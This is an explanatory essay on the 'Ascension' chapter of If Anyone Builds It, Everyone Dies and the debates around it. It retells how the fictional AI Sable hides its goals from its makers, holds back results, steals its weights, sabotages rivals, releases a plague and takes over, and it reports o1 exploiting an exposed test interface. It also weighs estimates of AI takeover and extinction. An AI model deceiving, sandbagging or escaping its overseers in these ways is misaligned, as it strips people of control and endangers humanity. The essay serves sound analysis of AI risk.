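# "Ascension": how the AI Sable ends humanity in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

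## What happens in the chapter and what its authors say it shows

"Ascension" is the ninth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The middle part of the book is a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that built it, takes control of the world and becomes far more intelligent than any human. In "Ascension", the last of these chapters, Sable uses the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, and nobody survives.

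The book is about superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, including science, engineering and strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if any group builds one with methods and understanding remotely like the present ones, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) quotes this as their thesis. They do not say that every possible superintelligence would be lethal, and the last scene of the story relies on there being harmless ones.

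Part I of the book argues for its thesis, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the argument claim by claim. Engineers grow a modern AI rather than design it piece by piece. An automatic training process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system gives good answers, and nobody can tell from the finished weights how it will behave. A system that has become good at reaching goals acts as though it wants things, in the sense that a chess program wants to win. Its wants will probably differ from what its makers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but it produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. An AI with strange wants would have uses for the world's resources that leave no place for people, and people would lose a conflict with it.

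Two research problems recur in this argument and in the story. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Interpretability is the problem of working out from an AI's internal numbers how it thinks and what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity is nowhere near solving either for a superintelligence.

### Sable before "Ascension"

SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the plot in order. The story begins in the near future at an AI company called Galvanic. Its new model, Sable, has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic sets it to work overnight on hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem still unsolved when the book came out. The run uses 200,000 processors for sixteen hours. AI in Context's *Differences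 between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video version of the story, quotes the book's estimate that a human would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts, counting each string of numbers as one word. During the night Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants outside Galvanic's control. It hides this conclusion and holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the proof would attract attention. Galvanic is pleased with the results and releases Sable to corporate customers.

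In Chapter 8 Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gathers money and helpers, and sabotages rival AI projects. It cannot yet make itself much smarter, because further training might change its goals and it does not understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. Sable then engineers a plague that spreads from a laboratory in San Francisco and gives its victims cancer. It still needs people to keep its infrastructure running, so it wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save. The world gives every available AI processor to a smaller version of Sable, which designs treatments for individual patients. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. The chapter ends by addressing the reader as a patient whose AI doctor has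 just diagnosed cancer.

### The ascent

For a while the world carries on. A dwindling number of people look after power plants and data centres alongside robots and many other machines, all of which Sable operates. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable makes a breakthrough in interpretability and comes to understand its own thinking completely. It can now write a better version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. The improved Sable writes a better version still, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in the story it quickly produces a superintelligence.

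The new mind finds the robots and nuclear reactors that humans build hopelessly inefficient, so it turns to molecular nanotechnology, which uses machines the size of molecules to build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the appeal with an analogy to toy bricks. Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and hoping some lock together. A ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, does better by joining small ready-made assemblies in a set order. Molecular nanotechnology would put each brick exactly where the builder wants it.

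Sable starts from the ribosome. Proteins hold their folded shape mostly through weak attractions, which the book compares to static cling, and this limits the strength of anything made of protein. After about a week of experiments, Sable has what the book calls neo-ribosomes, improved versions that work with molecules containing more covalent bonds, the strong links that hold diamond together. Each test is quick because such small parts have almost no distance to travel, and Sable runs a great many tests at once. The early neo-ribosomes help make better ones, which speed up the next round of tests.

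The superintelligence uses these tools to build factories too small to see and as strong as diamond. The factories copy themselves and assemble complex structures out of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. Their number may double as often as once an hour. At that rate, a single factory would have nearly seventeen million descendants after a day, if no resource ran short. The superintelligence also builds quantum computers that run colder than empty space, and fusion reactors in which finely arranged magnetic coils steer hydrogen and boron nuclei together. It has reason to hurry because stars have limited fuel and distant galaxies are moving away.

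Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence probably kills the remaining humans deliberately, but they leave this open and describe several ways its building work would kill them anyway. As its fusion plants multiply, they become limited by how fast the Earth can shed their heat. The superintelligence lets the Earth grow hotter and boils the oceans as a coolant so that it can generate much more power for a short time. Anyone still alive dies when solar collectors cover the land and destroy the crops, or when a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors around the sun that capture much of its light, leaves the Earth in the dark.

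The Earth and the other solid planets then become computers, factories and interstellar probes. The probes reach other stars and do the same there, in some places perhaps to living things that would one day have built civilisations. Much later and far away, the expansion meets aliens who solved their own alignment problem and whose superintelligences share their values. These aliens survive, but they cannot expand into the galaxies that something from Earth has already taken. When they consider what those galaxies might have held, they wish that humans had never existed.

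### What the authors predict

In a short coda after the story, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss what they mean it to predict. According to SuperSummary, they present only the ending as a prediction, meaning that humanity has no chance against a superintelligence if companies and countries keep racing to build one. They do not predict Sable's design or methods, Galvanic's precautions, or the date. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Nobody can predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they describe predicting that you will lose as "an easy call."

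The comparison with Stockfish answers one objection well. Finding a hole in Sable's plan doesn't show that people would win, just as spotting one of Stockfish's traps doesn't show that you would win the game. But this reasoning works in chess because we know before the game starts that Stockfish is much the stronger player and is trying to beat you. For a future AI, both claims need an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for them in Part I and assume them in the story.

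Their website adds a claim about the technology. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the chapter "our actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They are less sure of any single device than of the general level. Which machines a superintelligence would invent is hard to foresee, they say, while it is easier to foresee that its machines would work close to the limits that physics sets. For each speculation in the chapter they give a pointer to earlier work:

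- Biologists are already trying to make artificial ribosomes.
- "Star lifting" is a proposal for drawing hydrogen out of a star and fusing it in reactors that would waste less of the energy than the star does.
- For the boiling oceans they cite Robert Freitas, who coined the word "ecophagy" for self-replicating machines consuming a planet's living things.
- The aliens lead to a 2021 paper by Robin Hanson on why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations.

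Yudkowsky and Soares also say the chapter is meant to give a sense of scale and of the stakes. They write that it "doesn't actually matter" how near a superintelligence gets to the physical limits. They want readers to remember that the damage would very probably not stop at one planet. They are confident that humanity loses and fairly confident that the winner's technology would be extreme. The boiling oceans and the coils of the fusion reactor are an informed guess, and the book's case would survive if that guess were wrong.

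### Why the story takes this route

*Why did you pick this setup?* acknowledges that any detail in a story about the future could be wrong. The authors wrote one anyway because some readers find a danger more real when they can picture a path to it. They set it close to the present because a later date would have meant inventing more of the world around it. They also sketch other openings that would have worked. In one, AI progress stalls for a decade until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is no breakthrough, but AIs take over more and more of the economy until they could cut people out if they acted together. The authors expect the true course of events to be stranger than anything they could get a reader to accept, which makes their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

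Yudkowsky and Soares say it is an easy call that nearly all of these paths end in human extinction. One story cannot establish that, and they admit that ten or a hundred would be more convincing. They invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story of their own. In their experience, the stories that end well depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The dispute then returns to the arguments in Part I, which they say "are what ultimately carry the case".

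In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they also chose the slow pace, because they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as it could, and the plot could then have gone straight from the first pages of Chapter 7 to the contents of Chapter 9. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a fast takeoff, a rapid rise of AI from below human ability to far above it, entirely plausible, and point out that most of the world learned of the atomic bomb on the day that one fell on Japan. But they thought readers would find a fast takeoff harder to believe. The months of theft, persuasion and disease in Chapter 8 are therefore meant to show how many options an escaped AI would have, not to forecast how long a takeover would take.

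### How the events match the argument of Part I

Nobody at Galvanic decides that Sable should want to escape. Sable was trained on games and hard problems, and the habits that helped with them, such as seeking knowledge and using resources efficiently, still influence its behavior during the overnight run. This part of the story illustrates the book's claims that a system trained to succeed comes to want things and that those wants will surprise its makers. The website's index to the story, *Part II*, includes the phrase "weird and unintended preferences". Galvanic overlooks the change because its engineers cannot read the mind they have grown.

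The authors deliberately made Galvanic, the company in the story, fairly careful. If Sable had escaped from careless people, they explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, readers might have attributed its success to the authors' cynicism about AI companies. They believe that the most reckless real companies would be less careful than Galvanic, and that those companies are the ones that matter, because a superintelligence still gets built if three companies hold back and a fourth does not.

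Chapter 8 uses an AI that is not yet a superintelligence to illustrate the claim that humans would lose. AI Frontiers interprets the chapter as showing that even a machine like a "moderately genius human" would win, because it can copy itself at will, think faster and work without rest.

The week it takes to invent neo-ribosomes in "Ascension" reflects the book's claims about speed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in Chapter 1 that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a human on existing hardware. At that speed, a week is equivalent to about 190 years of human thought. Physical experiments do not speed up in proportion, so the small distances and many parallel tests matter to the plot. The boiled oceans illustrate the claim that an AI can destroy people without hating them. AI Frontiers compares this to how people treat orangutans. Most people wish the animals well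 but still clear their forests because they want the land.

The interpretability breakthrough may be the most telling event in the chapter, though its place in the argument is less obvious. For three years Sable has the same problem its makers had. It too was grown, and it cannot safely build a smarter successor until it knows how to pass on its goals. When it finally understands itself, it has what Galvanic lacked. Sable and the distant aliens each solve the alignment problem for themselves, while humans went ahead without a solution.

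### What the chapter adds once control is gone

When "Ascension" opens, people have already lost the means to stop Sable. Sable controls the robots, the sick depend on treatments it designs, and the processors that might have run a competing AI are running a smaller version of Sable. All of this happened before any recursive self-improvement or the first neo-ribosome.

On the website's nanotechnology page, the authors write that they deliberately left any general ability to build things atom by atom out of the takeover in their story. They believe that a superintelligence would probably gain such an ability, and that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of the world and nobody could stop it. But they write that this guess is not critical to the book's argument, since humanity would lose even if such technology were impossible.

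The takeover in Chapters 7 and 8 therefore does not require self-replicating molecular factories or a rapid leap to superintelligence, two ideas that readers of such stories often doubt. A critic of those chapters would have to dispute other events, such as the theft of the weights, the plague, or the failure of anyone to work out who is behind it. The two doubts do count against "Ascension", where both the factories and the leap occur.

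The chapter explains the word "everyone" in the book's title. At the end of Chapter 8, humanity is sick, shrinking and no longer in charge, but many people are still alive, and Sable has a use for some of them. For humanity to go extinct, Sable must stop needing human labour and must prefer some other use of the planet to leaving the survivors alone. Nanotechnology ends the need for labour, though it may not be required for that. Robots were already replacing workers who had died, and given enough years they could presumably have replaced the rest. If so, the neo-ribosomes determine how soon the last people become unnecessary and how much of the universe is lost with them.

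The other step depends on what Sable wants rather than on its engineering ability. A machine with fusion power and the materials of several planets could leave a few million people a habitable Earth while giving up little. Sable does not, because Yudkowsky and Soares have given it preferences that have nothing to do with people. Part I gives their reasons for expecting a real superintelligence to have such preferences.

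## Arguments about goals: why a superintelligence would leave no humans alive

The ending of "Ascension" rests on four assumptions that Yudkowsky and Soares make about Sable:

1. It can make itself smarter without changing what it wants.
2. No other AI is strong enough to oppose it.
3. Nothing it wants requires people to be alive.
4. It gets more of what it wants by using the Earth than by leaving it alone.

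The first two mostly explain how Sable comes to rule the planet alone. The other two determine whether anyone survives, and even some researchers who take AI takeover seriously doubt them.

### Improving itself without changing its goals

In Chapter 8, Sable puts off improving itself because it judges every plan by its current goals. A smarter successor with different goals would be a rival and would spend the world's resources on things Sable doesn't want.

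The interpretability breakthrough in Chapter 9 lets Sable check a successor's preferences before switching it on. The check has to work every time, because each later version would inherit any error and protect it just as it would have protected the original goal.

Nobody knows whether a mind can understand itself that well, and a smarter mind may be harder to understand. If Sable gets this wrong, its goals would drift over the generations, and the final superintelligence would have goals Sable never had. That would be a disaster for Sable, but it would help humans only if the drift happened to lead towards caring about them. The more hopeful possibility is that an AI that cannot solve the problem holds back, as Sable does for three years.

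Companies in 2026 are not holding back in this way. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He warned that the process could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

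Code is a poor measure of progress, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a better one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

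Even the top of that range is far from Sable's ascent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention, though they may be able to soon. But while Sable reaches full interpretability before it improves itself, real companies have already begun to use AI to build better AI with interpretability still incomplete. If they continue this way, AI goals could change from one generation to the next without any human or AI being able to tell.

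### Amodei's waiting period

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of development overall. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

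Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay is at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

Sable waits until it understands itself, whereas Amodei's wait ends on a set date. In two or three months, researchers could test a model and catch some faults, but they might still not understand its goals. The training delay is closer to Sable's rule, because Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

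The waiting period may not delay superintelligence by much either. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds it to a model of AI progress built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. In September Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The exact delays come from a single forecasting model, but the reason they are short would apply to any company that already has an AI model nearly as good as its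 new one.

### A world without rivals

Sable has no equal because it sabotages other projects and then occupies the processors that a competitor would need. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story has a single AI "in part because it's realistic". The present industry is more crowded. Lotz reports that, according to Amodei, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the pace METR measured, a few months is a modest lead. That lead would be decisive if an AI could go from human level to superintelligence in weeks, so the assumption of a single AI depends heavily on a fast takeoff, which some reviewers of the book reject.

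Rivals would protect people only if at least one of them wanted people alive or had some use for them. Otherwise, competition could make things worse for people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes several AIs in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow. An AI that left room for humans might lose a substantial share of its resources to the others. Even if only some of the AIs wanted to expand quickly, they would still do so unless the rest agreed on limits with them or fought them.

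Even a world with millions of running AIs could contain only a few independent sets of goals, as an incident described in Amodei's September essay suggests. In the incident, which involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The incident doesn't show, however, that AIs from competing companies would join forces.

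### Killing on purpose and killing as a side effect

The technologies in Chapter 9 include botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known. According to the authors' notes on the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drones the size of small insects already exist and could deliver it. A superintelligence might use such a weapon to remove a threat. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and adds that an AI might act early to stop people from creating other AIs.

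This motive applies only if people can still cause trouble and killing them is easier or safer than disarming and monitoring them. Early in a takeover, they may be more useful alive. Sable needs workers in Chapter 8, and Greenblatt notes that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. Late in a takeover, they can do little harm, since people without advanced processors cannot build a rival. The motive is strongest in between, when the AI can manage without humans but its hold on power is not yet secure. Sable is well past that point by the time it becomes superintelligent. But killing the survivors would then take so little effort that an AI indifferent to them might do it to remove even a tiny risk.

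An AI could kill everyone as a side effect of its actions even if humans posed no threat to it. This requires an AI that wants more energy and matter than it can get while leaving the Earth habitable, can build on a planetary scale, and has no wish strong enough to make it leave room for people. This route to extinction is more robust than one that starts from a human threat, because it doesn't depend on what humans can still do.

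Greenblatt also considers an AI that wants to do something to humans in particular because they are so prominent in its training. It might rewire their minds without consent, which he counts as death if the change is drastic enough. He thinks this is unlikely.

### Why an AI would want so much

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against some people's hope for an easygoing superintelligence that uses a few power stations' worth of energy and stops there. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence.

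His example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

Yudkowsky also argues, more technically, that an AI produced by training might have a hundred different wants, and that probably at least one would have no natural limit, so a little more energy would always help satisfy it. One such want is enough to make the AI enclose the Sun. Even a lazy AI might build tireless servants, because that would be the easiest way to get things done.

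The test of o1 is weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows a model working hard at a task that people had set, which is different from wanting ever more of the universe. The argument from a hundred wants is better, because it requires only one of them to be open-ended, in only one of the AIs that people build. But it depends on what is likely in minds that nobody has yet examined, and one of the other ninety-nine wants might concern people.

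### The price of sparing humanity

Greenblatt bases his objection on that possibility. He agrees that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, most likely through its industrial expansion. But he thinks keeping them alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the AI would spread through the universe for billions of years, he estimates that the delay would lose it well under a billionth of all the resources it would ever reach. Leaving the whole Earth in good condition would take more than saving only the people, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. Even a very slight wish to keep humans alive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

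Such a wish could come from the AI's training or from trade with someone other than humans. For example, the AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. The aliens in "Ascension" regret that humans ever existed, but a different species might have rewarded the AI for keeping some alive.

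Slight concern for humans would not always be enough to protect them. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay for their sake, and an AI in a race might be unable to. An AI might also never act on such a small priority, just as people and organisations rarely act on theirs. And an AI that cared slightly about humans could still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

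In what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI that has taken over has at least a slight motive to keep people alive and, if it does, an 80% chance that the motive is enough. Together, these give about a 70% chance that people are safe from the AI's expansion. After small adjustments for AIs that care much more about people and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The takeover itself adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and AIs with a specific wish to harm people add about 4. In total, he estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average.

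### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky wrote his post a year before Greenblatt's notes, against a cruder claim: the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. He begins by working out what the Earth's sunlight is worth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius R of about 6,370 kilometres, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of that radius, so the share that the Earth intercepts is

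πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. A superintelligence that left a gap in its Dyson swarm for the Earth would give up that share of its income. Bernard Arnault, the head of a luxury-goods group, had a fortune of $170 billion, and the same share of it comes to about $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He could if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky says that "if he wanted to" does almost all of the work.

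The same arithmetic shows how little people need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take more. An AI that cared about people could easily provide this much energy even in a much smaller Solar System, but a larger Solar System wouldn't make an AI that didn't care any more likely to provide it.

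People might be able to trade for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which take Freedonia 26 hours to make and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

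The calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist, and it doesn't compare the value of Sylvania's work with the value of its land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. A superintelligence could almost certainly produce more with the Earth's sunlight than humans could offer in exchange for it, especially if it had Sable's factories.

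This refutes the claim that a superintelligence would spare humans because space is big enough for everyone, and the hope that human labour will be valuable enough to keep people alive. It is a much weaker objection to Greenblatt's argument. Aliens who wanted humans alive would be trading for human survival itself, which the AI could not provide more efficiently by using the Earth for something else. Greenblatt also doesn't assume that the AI will be generous without a motive. He and Yudkowsky agree about what an indifferent superintelligence would do, but disagree about how likely complete indifference is.

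A sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes gives a better reply. He puts the chance of even slight concern for humans at no more than 10 to 15%, with most of that coming from dealings with aliens. He argues that an AI would care about actual people only if much of alignment had succeeded, and in that case there would probably have been no takeover. A half-successful attempt would more likely produce an AI that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work all day. As in the sucralose example, an AI can want something connected with people and find that living people are not the best way to get it.

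Greenblatt's argument also depends on what "slight" means. The same reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains a thousand points for each star it can use. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But sparing them might mean giving up a billionth of the reachable universe, which might be an entire galaxy. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars is worth a hundred trillion points to this AI, so it would let everyone die rather than give one up. Greenblatt's argument works if sparing humans takes far fewer stars, or if the AI cares less about each extra galaxy the more of them it has. He allows for this when he says that the result depends on the AI's exact preferences.

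Neither 85% nor 10% is based on a measurement, and nobody can currently make one. Part I of the book gives good reasons to expect an AI to want strange things, but that makes it hard to be sure that none of its wants would lead it to keep some people alive. Human extinction is therefore less certain than the loss of human control, which Greenblatt assumes. Even in his more hopeful estimate, about half of humanity dies, and the survivors might live in a shelter on a planet without oceans.

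## Physical calculations: replicating machines, waste heat and dismantled planets

We can calculate some of what a superintelligence could do if it wanted everything on Earth, because any machine it invented would still need energy and have to get rid of heat. Nobody knows whether chemistry allows factories like Sable's, and some reviewers of the book dismiss them as science fiction. People in the story have already lost control by the time Sable builds one, so whether such factories are possible affects how the story ends more than who wins.

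### Algae, ribosomes and diamond

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that general-purpose factories that copy themselves are possible because living things already include them. Algae are factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that run on sunlight and copy themselves. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain takes just over two. Their ribosomes can build any protein for which they receive instructions, and some proteins make things that are not protein, such as bone and wood.

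Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that engineers could do much better than cells. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and bonds between iron atoms are about as strong. The attractions that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker, perhaps hundreds of times. Yudkowsky and Soares think life uses these weak attractions because evolution works by small random changes. A slightly altered protein often does nearly the same job, while a random change to a rigid, tightly bonded structure is less likely to produce anything useful. Evolution also cannot go back and redesign. The giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs down the neck, round the main artery and up again, about fifteen feet in all, because the same route was short in fish.

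Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) works out what molecular machines an engineer might build. It analyses mechanosynthesis, which means pressing molecules together at chosen points until they bond. Drexler chose designs for ease of analysis over performance, so his computers are made of sliding diamond rods. Yudkowsky and Soares take from this book their figure of one hour for replicating machines to double in number, and consider it cautious because some organisms copy themselves faster. Sable also follows Drexler's route to such machines. He proposed starting with the machinery of cells and making it more machinelike, as Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* explains.

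Algae prove that tiny factories can copy themselves. Most of the chemists' objections are about whether factories as strong as diamond could do the same, which algae don't prove.

### The chemists' objections

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* describes Drexler's 1986 prediction that molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, would exist within 30 years. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought they would never be built. The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler* describes his two main objections. The "fat fingers" objection is that a reaction involves several atoms in a tiny space, and tools made of atoms are too bulky to hold them all. The "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom that bonds to a tool may not come off.

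Drexler and his colleagues answered that an assembler needs no fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without them. In a published 2003 exchange, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and asked how machines that depend on water could make materials that living things never make. His question also applies to Sable, which begins with ribosomes and eventually makes something like diamond.

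*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) has since answered part of the objection about sticky fingers. The team placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. They stood a tool molecule upright with a carbon pair at its tip, held on by a germanium atom. They moved the silicon towards it in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon, then pulled back. The bond to the germanium usually broke, and the carbon stayed on the silicon. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) points out that the tool never has to grip an atom and release it, because the carbon starts as part of the tool. The team placed a single pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts. The hardest step, which completed a pattern of eight atoms, worked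 in 27 of 32.

This is a long way from a factory. The team worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and its largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. Freitas (2000) estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that the smallest machine able to copy itself would need about 70 million atoms. With a 93% success rate per step, nine steps in a row succeed about half the time, and millions in a row essentially never do. A factory would need far fewer errors or a reliable way to repair them.

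Even a fast-thinking AI would struggle to simulate the reactions instead of testing them, because accurate simulations quickly require too much computation. With one standard method, doubling the number of electrons multiplies the computation by 128. Less demanding methods are unreliable when two outcomes are close in energy, and Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) ran into such a case in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. They calculated that the two bonds that compete when the tool pulls away have strengths of 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, too close to say which will break. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the germanium with carbon, which makes a stronger bond, and shortened the tool's legs. Theory suggested these changes would help, but the team had to run the experiment to find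 out how much. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

AI learned to predict how proteins fold, a similar problem, by training on more than a hundred thousand protein structures that biologists had measured. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanosynthesis.

In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones agrees that cells prove a sophisticated nanotechnology is possible. But he sees the softness of living things as good design, where Yudkowsky and Soares see a limit of evolution. Inside a cell, molecules jostle constantly, surfaces stick together, and water is so thick at that scale that inertia hardly matters. Parts that assemble themselves and change shape suit those conditions well. If Jones is right, it isn't clear that AI would help, because Drexler's programme did not stall for lack of clever engineers.

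Results so far support Jones. Cosma Shalizi's *Nanotechnology* (1995, updated July 2026) notes that even people whom Drexler inspired ended up with technology that was "wet, stochastic and dirty". Jones's argument is weaker against machines that work in a vacuum, where there is no water. Experts disagree about the best route. Open Philanthropy lists both Drexler and Jones among those who expect more from the biological route, while the physicist Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about placing atoms with microscopes.

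### A week of experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable only a week to make its neo-ribosomes, though they accept that experiments would slow it down. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. But they think a superintelligence would also find ways to spend less time on experiments. It could find the answer in old data, run many unreliable tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. It could also engineer a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, to avoid waiting for human laboratory workers.

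Their historical examples support a smaller claim than the story needs. The Human Genome Project finished only two years early on a fifteen-year schedule. Astronomers tested general relativity on new data in 1919, more than three years after Einstein completed it, though physicists could have trusted it sooner because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Mechanosynthesis has few such earlier observations to draw on. The small size of Sable's parts is a better argument. Most of the time in today's experiments goes on positioning and imaging rather than on the reactions themselves. AI is already taking over some of that work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory can manipulate individual molecules.

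A week therefore looks optimistic, though nobody can rule it out. Sable could take ten years, since nobody is left who could stop it.

### Four days of doubling

Suppose Sable builds one factory with a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about that of a bacterium, and the number of factories doubles every hour. After n hours, their total mass is 10⁻¹⁵ × 2ⁿ kilograms. It reaches 10¹⁵ kilograms when 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which takes 100 doublings, or just over four days. By Freitas's estimate, that mass is nearly as much as all the carbon in living things. The starting mass hardly matters, because starting with a factory a thousand times heavier would reach the same total only ten hours sooner.

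Nothing limits the replication for the first few days, but half of the 10¹⁵ kilograms appears in the final hour. Freitas, following Drexler, assumes that building a kilogram of such machinery takes about 100 million joules. At that rate, the final hour needs about 80 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Factories that captured all of that sunlight and used no other energy would need about a week to build the whole 10¹⁵ kilograms. At the 10% efficiency that Freitas assumes for small solar-powered machines, they would need more than two months.

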